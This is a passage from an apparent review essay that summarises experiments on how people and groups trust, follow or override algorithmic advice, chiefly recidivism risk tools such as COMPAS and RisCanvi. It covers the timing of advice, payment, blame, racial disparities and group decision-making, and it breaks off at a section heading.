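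In the sentencing case, respondents may have had a good reason to prefer the prosecutor. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a lenient recommendation carries more weight from someone whose job is to seek punishment. An algorithm has no interest in seeking punishment, so its leniency cannot be informative in this way.

People's stated opinions of algorithms often poorly predicted how they used them. One respondent wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another wrote "Algorithms are good" but gave the algorithm's forecasts no weight. Respondents were also more negative than positive about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing.

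The recidivism experiment does not isolate a preference for machines, because the descriptions of the algorithm and the poll differed in more than the label. Respondents read that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed the algorithm from thousands of past defendant records. A statistical model based on thousands of cases may well deserve more weight than a poll of 286 people. The few respondents who said they trusted the algorithm mostly said it was accurate, but the experimenters had deliberately left out its past accuracy, so these respondents had apparently inferred it from the description.

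### Provenance and apparent fairness

It can be sensible to infer a model's quality from its provenance (who built it, from what data and for what purpose). *In AI We Trust?* (2019), which asked online participants to rate imagined decision processes, found that trust increased when the description included how the model had been trained and tested. Whether trust should increase depends on the details. A judge has a reason to trust a tool more after learning that its designers tested it on local defendants, but less for sentencing after learning that its designer never meant it for that use, as was true of COMPAS in the Zilly case.

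A developer's reputation is weaker evidence. Correll and colleagues put the name of a prestigious university on their discriminatory model as an appeal to authority. The name appeared on all three displays, so their results cannot show how much it added, but they do show that a very bad model can carry such a name. The name would be better evidence if the institution published its tests and risked its reputation if they were wrong.

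Fairness matters in its own right, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. For *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built several recidivism models from ProPublica's data and let people explore the tradeoffs between them. In one set of models, reducing the disparity in errors between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. Someone who judged accuracy by equal treatment would have chosen the least accurate model in that set.

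After using the researchers' interactive displays of these tradeoffs, 22.3 per cent of participants trusted the algorithm's predictions more and 25.1 per cent trusted them less. Some gained trust because they now understood the choices involved, while others lost it because they learned that developers could adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted. Participants also reacted differently to the same accuracy of about 70 per cent. One thought it was "fairly good", while another lost trust because of the "large error rate". Correct information about a model may therefore not bring people's trust closer together if they start with different expectations or care about different errors.

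### Expertise

Results are mixed on whether experts choose better evidence. Kennedy and colleagues found no significant differences between lawyers, paralegals and law enforcement staff in any of their three experiments, and had too few judges to analyse separately. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals differed from laypeople mainly in making less use of good advice.

People who know statistics can also disagree about whether to trust a model. In a small pilot study, Ooge and Verbert (2021, *Trust in Prediction Models*) interviewed four people who worked with food and agriculture and knew predictive modelling well. Each explored charts of a model's food price forecasts without knowing how the model worked. Two trusted it throughout and two did not, although their expertise was similar.

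The most prominent influence on their trust was whether the forecasts matched their expectations, similar to the agreement that swayed Lu and Yin's participants. Agreement can be better evidence for an expert, who is more likely to be right about the market. But relying on it again favours a model that shares the expert's mistakes. The participants also wanted to know where the data came from and how the model worked, and the answers could have revealed its weaknesses. One said that a forecast from an official body such as the World Bank might be more reliable than one from a university, while another assumed that the researchers were competent and accepted the forecast for that reason.

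The model was a simple curve that Ooge and Verbert had fitted to past prices for illustration and extended five years into the future. Two participants trusted it more after seeing how closely it followed past prices. But a close match to the prices used to fit the curve showed little about how well it would predict new ones.

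## From trust to decision in experiments with recidivism tools

People can trust a recidivism tool and still rarely change their predictions because of it. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 online participants to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would have a new arrest within three years. More than three quarters said they trusted the tool, yet participants who answered before seeing its estimate changed only 10 per cent of their yes-or-no predictions after seeing it. Whether people act on their trust depends on how sure they are of themselves, whether they have already answered, what they expect to gain or lose, and what they are trying to achieve.

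### How far people follow the tool

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) gave 50 cases from ProPublica's Broward County data to 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and answered again. They knew the model was right 68 per cent of the time. They changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 per cent, and their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent.

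The figure of 7.6 per cent understates the model's influence, because participants had agreed with it in 72 per cent of cases before they saw its advice. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times (23 per cent). In the other 50 changes, participants dropped an answer that the model had supported. They should have switched to the model's answer more often, since the two accuracies imply that it was right in about 64 per cent of the disagreements.

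Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that lenient advice had more effect. Participants changed 8.5 per cent of their predictions when the model predicted no reoffending and 5.7 per cent when it predicted reoffending. But they had disagreed with lenient advice more often, in 33 per cent of cases compared with 19 per cent. The published counts imply that when participants disagreed with the model, they switched to a lenient prediction about 22 per cent of the time and to a harsh one about 28 per cent. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people find lenient advice more persuasive.

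Tools appear more influential when people estimate the probability of an arrest than when they predict yes or no. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for both. After seeing the tool's estimate, participants moved their own 37 per cent of the way towards it on average, but their yes-or-no predictions matched the tool's only slightly more often (65.4 per cent of the time, up from 61.7). Someone who first says 70 per cent, sees the tool's 40 and moves 37 per cent of the way ends up at 59, and will probably still predict an arrest. Participants also predicted an arrest in about a quarter of the cases where they had put the chance below 50 per cent. Researchers who collect only one kind of answer could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same people, depending on which kind they collect.

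### Confidence in one's own judgement

A person who trusts a tool may override it because they trust themselves more. This is sensible if they really are more accurate, but people seem to be bad at telling. For Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, 554 online participants each considered 25 felony defendants and estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or have a new arrest before trial. Some of them also saw the estimate of a model about as accurate as COMPAS. The researchers scored every estimate by a standard formula:

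score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30 per cent scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. Participants averaged 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone averaged 0.807. Of the participants who saw the tool's estimates, 24 per cent scored higher than the tool and 64 per cent scored lower. More confident participants tended to score lower.

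Green and Chen asked participants how they had used the tool, and 156 described a strategy. About half started from the tool's estimate and adjusted it, while 37 per cent formed their own view first and then took the tool into account. Both groups averaged 0.79. The ten people who simply followed the tool averaged 0.81, and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. These last two groups are very small, but the pattern fits the overall result that people's adjustments mostly made the tool's estimates worse.

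Participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their own 25 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the outcomes. Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested 1,156 people on 40 defendants each, using six versions of the task. In one version participants learned the outcome after every estimate, and even they could not tell how accurate the tool had been. But everyone used the same tool, so its apparent accuracy varied only with the cases each person drew, which left little difference to detect.

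Green and Chen also found that participants did not rely on the tool more when its estimates were better, and in three of the five versions that included the tool, they relied on it less. But this comparison scores the estimates against what defendants later did, which participants could not know, so it is partly a test of hindsight. An estimate of 40 per cent risk, for example, scores 0.84 or 0.64 depending on what the defendant later does.

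#### Professionals in Catalonia

Professionals may be better at judging both themselves and a tool. Researchers in Catalonia, where prison staff use a risk tool called RisCanvi, compared 541 online participants with 68 people who had relevant training. The trained group included criminology students, data scientists and staff who use RisCanvi at work. Participants estimated the chance that each of 11 people leaving prison would return to prison for a violent offence within two years. Most then saw an estimate from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own.

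The trained participants' average AUC was 0.64 before they saw the model's estimate and 0.71 after. In one online group that did the same task, it rose from 0.58 to 0.67. Specialists in criminology and prison work revised their estimates in 37 per cent of cases, online participants in about 26 per cent and data scientists in 13 per cent. Online participants were slightly more confident than the trained group, despite being less accurate. Unlike these specialists, the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave little weight to advice from anyone. However, an AUC based on 11 cases is imprecise, and one group of 14 professionals was initially no more accurate than the online participants.

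In group discussions afterwards, specialists said they kept their first estimate when they felt confident in it. The real RisCanvi calculates its score from ratings that staff enter, and some who used it said they sometimes lowered one rating to offset a high one elsewhere, so that the final score matched what they considered appropriate. The records of such a case would show that the professional agreed with the tool, even though they had made the decision without it.

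### Answering before seeing the score

If people stick to their first answers, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn, asking for an answer before showing the tool's estimate could reduce reliance. Showing the estimate at the start could increase reliance, because people may take it as a starting point and adjust too little, a bias known as anchoring. Several of the versions that Green and Chen tested are relevant here. The last column of the table shows how much further participants raised their estimates above the tool's for black defendants than for white ones.

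| Version of the task | Average score | Racial gap in departures from the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 0.750 | does not apply |
| Tool's estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 2.3 points |
| Own estimate first, then the tool's | 0.782 | 0.6 points |
| Tool's estimate shown, outcome revealed afterwards | 0.751 | 4.1 points |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | does not apply |

Participants did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the tool's. Part of the improvement was already present in these first estimates, which scored 0.772 on average, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the tool. The first estimates also improved as the task went on, so participants seem to have learned from the tool's estimates in earlier cases.

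Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of anchoring either. About half of their participants gave an estimate before seeing the tool's, and their final estimates were an average of 13.3 points from it. For people who saw the tool's estimate immediately, the average gap was 16.1 points. One possible reason is that a visible gap between the two numbers draws attention to the tool. Some of the Catalan participants said they slowed down and reconsidered when the model's estimate was far from theirs. But answering first made no difference to how often people's yes-or-no answers matched the tool's, and accuracy was about 57 per cent either way. The small benefit that Green and Chen found is therefore uncertain.

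More surprisingly, revealing outcomes removed almost all the benefit of the tool. On the first case, 43 per cent of participants in this version gave exactly the tool's estimate. After they had seen one outcome, an average of 26 per cent did so on later cases, and many began to answer 0 or 100. Because every outcome is either 0 or 100, an estimate of 40 per cent can look wrong every time, even if it is well calibrated. These participants may have misunderstood what a probability is for, without losing trust in the tool.

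Grgić-Hlača and colleagues detected no change in reliance when they revealed the outcome after each yes-or-no prediction. They also varied the order of the cases so that the model was mostly right at the start for some participants and mostly wrong for others. This had no detectable effect either, which counts against the idea that early errors cause a lasting drop in reliance. But with only 20 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

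### What people gain by following

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tested whether money would make people use the model more. They paid new groups of 20 participants under different schemes, three of which appear in the table. The middle column follows from the payments. Under the third scheme, for example, matching the model always earned 10p, while departing from it earned 50p if the participant was right and lost 20p if the participant was wrong. Departing therefore earned more on average only if the participant's chance of being right was above 43 per cent.

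| Payment for each prediction | How sure one must be for departing to pay | Predictions changed after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | does not apply | 7.6% |
| Gain 20p if right, lose 20p if wrong | 50% | 7.4% |
| Gain 10p for matching the model; for departing, gain 50p if right, lose 20p if wrong | 43% | 13.8% |
| Gain 10p for matching the model; for departing, gain 20p if right, lose 50p if wrong | 86% | 15.5% |

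Paying for accuracy had no effect, while paying people to match the model roughly doubled the share of predictions they changed. But the participants do not seem to have worked out what would earn them most. The third scheme gave them less financial incentive to follow the model than payment for accuracy did, yet they changed their answers far more often. The fourth gave them a much stronger incentive than the third but had about the same effect. Perhaps people take any offer of money for following the model as a sign that the experimenters want them to follow it. A court rule that requires judges to explain every override might work similarly, although this experiment did not test one.

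Payment can also change predictions without changing reliance. Participants predicted reoffending less often (by 6.8 percentage points), even before seeing any advice, when false positives cost them more than false negatives, and more often (by 10.9 points) when false negatives cost more. Neither payment scheme affected how often they changed their answer after seeing the advice. In their 2022 experiment on agreement, Fogliato and colleagues offered some participants 36 cents for correctly predicting an arrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting none, and offered others the reverse. They found no evidence that this affected predictions or reliance, so the effect of payment on predictions may depend on how large the penalties are.

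### Blame

Judges earn no bonus for following a risk tool, but they may follow it to avoid blame. The legal scholar Harry Surden describes a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score that the judge ignored, so following the tool is safer for the judge. This pressure could lead even someone who doesn't trust the tool at all to follow it. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system that had flagged a student as possibly suicidal, because he might be liable.

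*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In its first study, two samples of Americans (923 and 1,842 people) read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another crash and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

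Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone (by 9 per cent of the scale), and they also assigned more blame to a judge who rejected the advice (by 6 per cent). The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant, and advice from an algorithm had about the same effect as advice from a probation officer. A second study with 1,423 people found no significant effect of the algorithm in either direction.

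When a judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 per cent more blame than those with the least. Some respondents also blamed judges who followed the advice for not using their own judgement. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view explains about two thirds of the effect that following the algorithm had on blame, but they warn that the estimate is not very robust. The effect itself was too small to be significant in that study.

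Judges may still follow risk tools out of fear of blame, because that fear depends on how they expect the public to react. A judge who agrees with Surden will feel the pressure even if voters would be more forgiving. The experiments also covered only wrongful release. A judge who jails a harmless defendant is much less likely to face blame, since nobody can see that the defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This gives judges a reason to override recommendations to release more readily than recommendations to detain, whatever they think of the tool.

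### Defendants' race

People may also respond differently to the same tool depending on the defendant's race. In their experiment with 554 participants, Green and Chen compared the estimates of people who saw the tool with those of people who did not. They measured the weight participants gave the tool's estimate, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided estimate, the weight was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones (p = 0.02). When it was lower, the weights were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60. Participants also went above the tool's estimate in 30 per cent of cases with black defendants and 22 per cent with white ones. Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions".

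Part of the difference comes from double-counting criminal records. Participants raised their estimates above the tool's for defendants with more past arrests and convictions, although the tool had already taken these into account. Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average. Once the researchers controlled for records and other characteristics, race had no significant association with departures from the tool's estimates, but it was still associated with the weight that participants gave to higher estimates.

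The experiment with 1,156 participants found an even larger difference. When the tool's estimate was higher and appeared with the case, participants gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Asking participants to make their own estimate first cut the difference from 0.38 to 0.07. But in that version Green and Chen measured the tool's influence against each person's first estimate, which might already have contained a racial bias. The gap in departures from the tool, shown in the table above, does not have this problem, and it also shrank.

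Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce the racial difference. They treated a result as significant only if p was below 0.001, a standard that Green and Chen's result for the tool's weight in the smaller experiment would not have met. Unlike Green and Chen's tool, theirs used race as an input, because every version they built without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to black ones. Green and Chen found the difference twice, so it is probably real under some conditions, but it does not appear every time people use risk scores.

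### How much trust explains

Trust seems to explain only a modest part of reliance on recidivism tools, because people's reliance on a tool appears to vary even when their opinion of it doesn't change. Participants gave the same tool more weight for some defendants than for others, and changed their answers about twice as often when they were paid to match the model. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the tool's estimates moved closer to those estimates than people who saw them immediately, yet about the same share of both groups said they trusted the tool (79 and 77 per cent).

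None of this shows what percentage of the variation in reliance trust explains. The closest figure comes from the study discussed earlier of a different AI system, in which people's stated willingness to rely on the system accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. The true share could be higher, because a short questionnaire measures trust imprecisely, or lower, because people who have just followed a tool may say they trust it in order to seem consistent.

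### Predicting and deciding

Most of these experiments asked for predictions, but a judge has to decide what to do with the defendant. A tool might change how people make that decision as well as how much risk they perceive. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 laypeople, about half of whom considered defendants awaiting trial. Three quarters of these participants decided whether to release or detain each defendant, and the rest estimated the risk. Some people in both groups saw a tool's estimate. Green and Chen used the second group's average estimate as the risk that the deciders perceived, because asking the deciders about risk might have made them think about it more.

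Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the tool and by 2.39 with it. Showing the tool lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 per cent and raised it by 8.7 points at 60 per cent. Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the tool expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

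The greater weight on risk widened the racial gap in detention, because black defendants had higher perceived risk on average. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the tool had changed only people's risk estimates. The detention rate would have been 5.6 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. When the change in how people weighed risk was included, the gap was 7.5 points. Detention fell for both groups, but by 4.9 points for white defendants and only 3.0 for black defendants.

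The steeper response to risk has another possible explanation. Without a tool, people probably disagree more about how risky a defendant is, so the average estimate is a poorer guide to what any one person thought. This alone would make decisions appear less sensitive to risk. If the tool brought people's estimates closer together, decisions would track the average more closely, even if nobody gave risk more weight.

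This explanation works less well for the other half of the experiment, where participants considered applications for government home improvement loans. The tool reduced the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, which should have led to many more approvals. But participants rejected 23.1 per cent of applications with the tool, compared with 22.1 per cent without it. They apparently became more cautious at any given level of risk. If the experiment had measured only predictions, the tool would have seemed a clear success, because it made people's estimates considerably more accurate.

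Real judges also consider matters that have little to do with risk. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with the sentences that Pennsylvania judges had imposed. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges sent 68 per cent of those with felonies to jail or prison, but only 21 per cent of those with misdemeanours. The two groups were almost equally likely to be arrested again (47 and 45 per cent). Participants, who had been asked only about arrests, predicted one for 66 per cent of the felony group and 59 per cent of the misdemeanour group. The judges were presumably punishing the more serious offence more severely, in line with the state's sentencing guidelines.

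## Whether groups rely on a model more than individuals do

Most of the experiments described so far studied people who decided alone, but juries, parole boards and teams of caseworkers decide together. A group can correct its members' mistakes as long as they don't all make the same ones. Suppose three people each predict reoffending correctly 65 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

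chance of a correct majority = 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72

If three people who are each right 65 per cent of the time all defer to one model with the same accuracy, the group is right only 65 per cent of the time, because all three votes repeat the model's answer.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, explain the theorem behind this gain. If every member is right more often than not and errs independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When members use the same model, their errors become less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same source.

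The group loses accuracy well before its members defer completely. If each of the three members adopts the model's answer in a random half of cases and judges alone in the rest, each is still right 65 per cent of the time, but their majority is right only 68 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested the members one by one would miss this loss. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. When three people agree after judging independently, they are right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when all three have copied the model. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related opinions as if they were independent.

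The 72 per cent figure is optimistic, because people who read the same file often make the same mistakes even without a model. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that the combined judgements of three people without AI help were right 87 per cent of the time, about 5 points lower than if their errors had been independent. The shortfall was only about 3 points among people who had used AI for the first fifteen cases and then worked without it, so using a model does not always make people's errors more alike.

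If members do form their own opinions, they have good reason to follow the model less than an individual would. A model as accurate as each of the three people in the example is right half the time when it disagrees with one of them. If its errors are independent of theirs, it is right only 42 per cent of the time when it disagrees with their majority.

### Groups and individuals using COMPAS

Chiang and colleagues found that groups followed COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, more than individuals did. They recruited 326 online workers in the United States to judge cases from Broward County. For each defendant, participants read eight facts, including age, race and past crimes, along with COMPAS's yes-or-no prediction. Everyone began alone with eight practice cases and learned the outcome after each one. COMPAS was right in five of the eight, and participants were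 about as accurate, averaging 63 per cent.

Participants then considered six more defendants without feedback. Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups that had to agree on each prediction by text chat. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct prediction. Individuals and group members had seen the same practice record, so different evidence about COMPAS cannot explain why they later relied on it to different degrees.

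The table compares their answers with those from a pilot study, in which people judged the same defendants without seeing COMPAS's predictions. The pilot's figures of 59 and 44 per cent are estimates based on its published averages.

| | Pilot, no advice | Individuals with COMPAS | Groups with COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer matches COMPAS | 42% | 60% | 73% |
| Answer differs when COMPAS is right (underreliance) | 59% | 37% | 24% |
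| Answer matches when COMPAS is wrong (overreliance) | 44% | 53% | 68% |
| Answer is correct | 47.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences between individuals and groups in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Groups accepted more of both the right and the wrong predictions, and these effects nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of the defendants in the pool. In 100 cases, accepting 13 per cent more of the 57 right predictions adds about seven correct answers, while accepting 15 per cent more of the 43 wrong ones removes six or seven. The groups' actual advantage of 2.5 points is slightly larger than this implies, probably because each individual or group judged only six defendants, so the share of wrong predictions varied.

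If groups and individuals accepted right and wrong advice at these same rates from a better model, one that is right 70 per cent of the time, groups would be about 5 percentage points more accurate than individuals. They would lose this advantage with a model that is right less than about 54 per cent of the time. The experiment was also too small to show that groups and individuals are equally accurate, because its results are compatible with groups being anywhere from about 4 points less accurate to 9 points more accurate.

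Individuals seem to have used the advice somewhat selectively. Compared with the pilot, they matched COMPAS 22 percentage points more often when it was right but only 9 points more often when it was wrong. Groups matched it more often than individuals did, by 13 points when it was right and 15 when it was wrong, so this further increase was not selective. The comparison with the pilot is rough because Chiang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to it.

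Following COMPAS was nevertheless a reasonable policy for these six defendants. People in the pilot were right less than half the time, and at that level a majority vote is less accurate than a single person. If three independent people were each right 47.5 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 46 per cent of the time. Copying COMPAS would have been right about 57 per cent of the time. But the groups could not have known this, since their members had matched COMPAS's accuracy in practice.

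#### Weaknesses in the comparison

Chiang and colleagues wanted groups of three, but some members dropped out or were inactive, which left 43 pairs and 49 groups of three. Of the 93 individuals, 22 worked alone only because the researchers could not find them a group in time. In the practice cases, people in the two conditions had been about equally accurate and had relied on COMPAS about equally, so these changes alone probably did not cause the difference.

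The chatroom is a more serious problem because its first message, by default, came from a "risk analysis bot" and repeated COMPAS's prediction. Group members saw the prediction twice, while individuals saw it once. Some of the groups' extra reliance may have come from this reminder rather than from deciding together.

### How groups used the advice

In the chat logs, groups differed in how they used the prediction, and some never mentioned it. Some began with it. In one group, a member opened by saying they had chosen "will not" like the model. Others used it to support a conclusion they had reached from the file. One participant argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, then added that the machine agreed. Members also argued against COMPAS, sometimes by pointing to the mistakes it had made in practice.

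Groups also used COMPAS to settle disagreements. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one member wrote. Chiang and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but by a simple calculation, these cases could account for nearly all of the groups' extra reliance. Suppose that each member independently favours COMPAS's answer 60 per cent of the time, as individuals did, that groups of three follow their majority, and that pairs adopt COMPAS's answer when they disagree.

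- A group of three ends up with COMPAS's answer 65 per cent of the time.
- A pair ends up with it 84 per cent of the time, because it departs from COMPAS only when both members want to.
- The average for 49 groups of three and 43 pairs is 74 per cent, and the observed figure was 73.

Repeating the calculation separately for right and wrong predictions gives 23 per cent underreliance and 65 per cent overreliance, close to the observed 24 and 68 per cent. If this is what happened, the extra reliance came from the way groups resolved disagreement, and no group member needed to trust COMPAS more than an individual did.

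The published results do not separate pairs from groups of three, so they cannot confirm that pairs relied on COMPAS more. One finding also counts against the explanation. Several days before the main experiment, participants predicted reoffending for eight defendants who differed mainly in race and in the seriousness of the charge. From these predictions, Chiang and colleagues identified 13 groups with high "cognitive diversity", in which even the two most similar members tended to weigh race and charge differently. These groups agreed with COMPAS 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the other 79 groups. If the explanation were right, they should have followed COMPAS more, because they should have had more disagreements to settle.

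The diverse groups were not detectably more accurate. They were also less even-handed with pairs of defendants who differed only in race, predicting reoffending 23 percentage points less often for the Black defendant than for the white one. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into these results because they had not planned these tests and had only 13 diverse groups.

The researchers offer other explanations for the groups' extra reliance. Members who kept mentioning COMPAS's prediction may have pressured the rest to agree, and people who found a case difficult may have gone along with whoever suggested following it. Seeing the prediction first could also have anchored everyone's opinion. Shared exposure might strengthen this effect, but hearing another member disagree might just as easily weaken it.

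Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the model when members hold weak, conflicting opinions and reject it when one member objects strongly. In one chat, a participant said that a defendant with one previous offence "could go either way" and noted that the model predicted reoffending. Another disagreed because the earlier offence dated from the defendant's youth, and the others quickly accepted this objection.

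### Confidence, fairness and credit

The confidence ratings fit this suspicion. Individuals were much less confident in their answers when they disagreed with COMPAS, but group members were not. When they correctly rejected a wrong prediction, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference when participants rejected a correct prediction or agreed with COMPAS.

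Greater confidence in correct rejections is useful, because someone who doubts a good decision might later reverse it. But consensus may also make group members more confident than the evidence warrants. The members had read the same file and seen the same prediction, so their agreement was less informative than agreement among independent witnesses.

Groups were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, at 56.9 and 58.7 per cent. Individuals were right about only 48.4 per cent of Black defendants, 14 points below their accuracy for white defendants. Groups had the smaller gap even though they relied more on COMPAS, which wrongly predicted reoffending for 44 per cent of the Black defendants in this pool who did not reoffend, against 11 per cent of the white ones. However, the accuracy gap was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly.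 The others included false positive rates, where the racial gap was 12 points for groups and 19 for individuals, and the treatment of defendants who were identical except for race. With so many measures, one significant difference could easily be due to chance.

After learning the outcomes, participants used a pie chart to divide the credit or responsibility for each prediction among themselves, COMPAS and any teammates. Chiang and colleagues scaled the shares so that 1 meant an equal share. For correct predictions, group members gave COMPAS more credit than individuals did (0.96 versus 0.89) and themselves less (1.01 versus 1.10). For wrong predictions, groups and individuals assigned responsibility to themselves and to COMPAS in similar ways. If people remember credit more readily than blame, a group could come to trust a tool more than its record justifies, though six cases are too few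 to show whether this happens.

The greater reliance did not come with a better understanding of COMPAS. Participants rated how strongly each of the eight facts influenced its predictions, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the facts' real importance, with an average correlation of 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members.

### Teams that resisted wrong advice

A logic-puzzle experiment by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, suggests the opposite. It compared 22 students who worked alone with teams of four. For each puzzle, students first chose one of four answers privately, then saw advice from what looked like an AI chatbot, whose answers the researchers had written beforehand. The advice was right on the first nine puzzles and wrong on six of the remaining ten.

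Natali and colleagues found that teams were less likely than individuals to show automation bias, defined as giving up a right first answer after seeing wrong advice. Teams and individuals were about equally likely to keep a wrong first answer after seeing right advice. Trust in AI rose during the experiment among both team members and individuals, so the teams' resistance to wrong advice does not seem to have come from distrust.

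The teams' final answers were also more accurate, at 75 to 79 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for individuals and 68 per cent for the AI. The teams' lead over the AI was not statistically significant. The analysis treated every answer as independent, but answers from the same team are not, so the true uncertainty is larger than the analysis suggests.

It is hard to tell how much of the reduction in automation bias was due to the way teams handled advice. Teams that saw the advice before talking gave no first answer as a team, so Natali and colleagues calculated one from the members' private answers, weighted by confidence. These teams then saw the advice and discussed the puzzle before giving a final answer. A teammate's argument could therefore have kept the team on a right answer or corrected a wrong one, even if the advice had no influence.

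#### Advice before or after discussion

Natali and colleagues also varied when teams saw the AI's answer. Some teams saw it first and then had two minutes to discuss the puzzle. Others discussed the puzzle for one minute, gave a team answer, saw the AI's answer and then had one more minute to reach a final answer.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Advice first | Discussion first |
| --- | --- | --- |
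| Members' private answers, combined | 58% | 50% |
| After discussion, before advice | not measured | 58% |
| Final answer | 79% | 75% |

Teams that held their discussion before seeing the AI's advice had less automation bias but more often kept a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. Natali and colleagues suggest that the discussion may have entrenched the team's opinion and left too little time to consider the AI's. They therefore favour having members answer privately first, then showing them the advice, then letting them discuss it.

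The experiment is too small to show which order is better. The paper describes six teams, but its statistics imply seven, three that saw the advice first and four that talked first. The final gap of 4 points equals about two of the 57 answers from the advice-first teams. Those teams also started with better private answers, and the discussion-first teams improved slightly more. The two groups of teams differed both in when they saw the advice and in how long they could discuss it.

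*Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports clearer effects from two laboratory experiments on prediction tasks. Teams adopted advice more readily when they received it early, which improved their decisions when the algorithm was good and worsened them when it was poor. Early advice also made teams try less to work out together how the available facts related to the outcome. The best time to show a model's prediction may therefore depend on how good the model is, which a court often does not know. A team that hopes to learn from its cases also has a reason to discuss them before seeing the prediction.

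### Pairs planning a trip

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) studied what makes a task difficult for a group with an AI adviser. They put 256 people into pairs and gave each pair three tasks. In each task, the pair had to choose the most efficient of ten travel routes. Each person first chose a route alone, and then the two discussed their choices in a chat. The AI then suggested a route, and the pair agreed on a final answer. The AI was wrong in one of the three tasks.

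The tasks varied in complexity and uncertainty. Simple tasks had four constraints, such as travel time and fare, and complex ones had eight. People received exact information in the low-uncertainty tasks, but only ranges or probabilities for things such as traffic and weather in the high-uncertainty ones.

| | Simple | Complex | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
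| Individual first answers correct | 76% | 55% | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final answers correct | 79% | 62% | 91% | 51% |
| Final answers matching the AI | 56% | 51% | 65% | 43% |

Uncertainty had a larger effect than complexity on both accuracy and agreement with the AI. A pair that always found the best route would have agreed with the AI in 67 per cent of tasks. The 65 per cent agreement in the low-uncertainty tasks suggests that people mostly worked out the answer themselves and accepted the AI's advice when it was right.

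When uncertainty was high, pairs spent longer on the decision after seeing the advice (108 seconds against 91) but followed it less. They were right 51 per cent of the time, but would have been right 67 per cent of the time if they had always followed the AI. This suggests that people do not always rely on a model when they cannot find the answer themselves. They may prefer their own uncertain guess, especially if they have already committed to one.

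Salimzadeh and Gadiraju credit the AI with the improvement from first to final answers, which was larger for complex tasks (7 points against 3). But the partners also talked to each other between those answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the discussion. It also did not test individuals with the same advice, so it cannot show whether pairs relied on the AI more than individuals would have.

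### Why the results conflict

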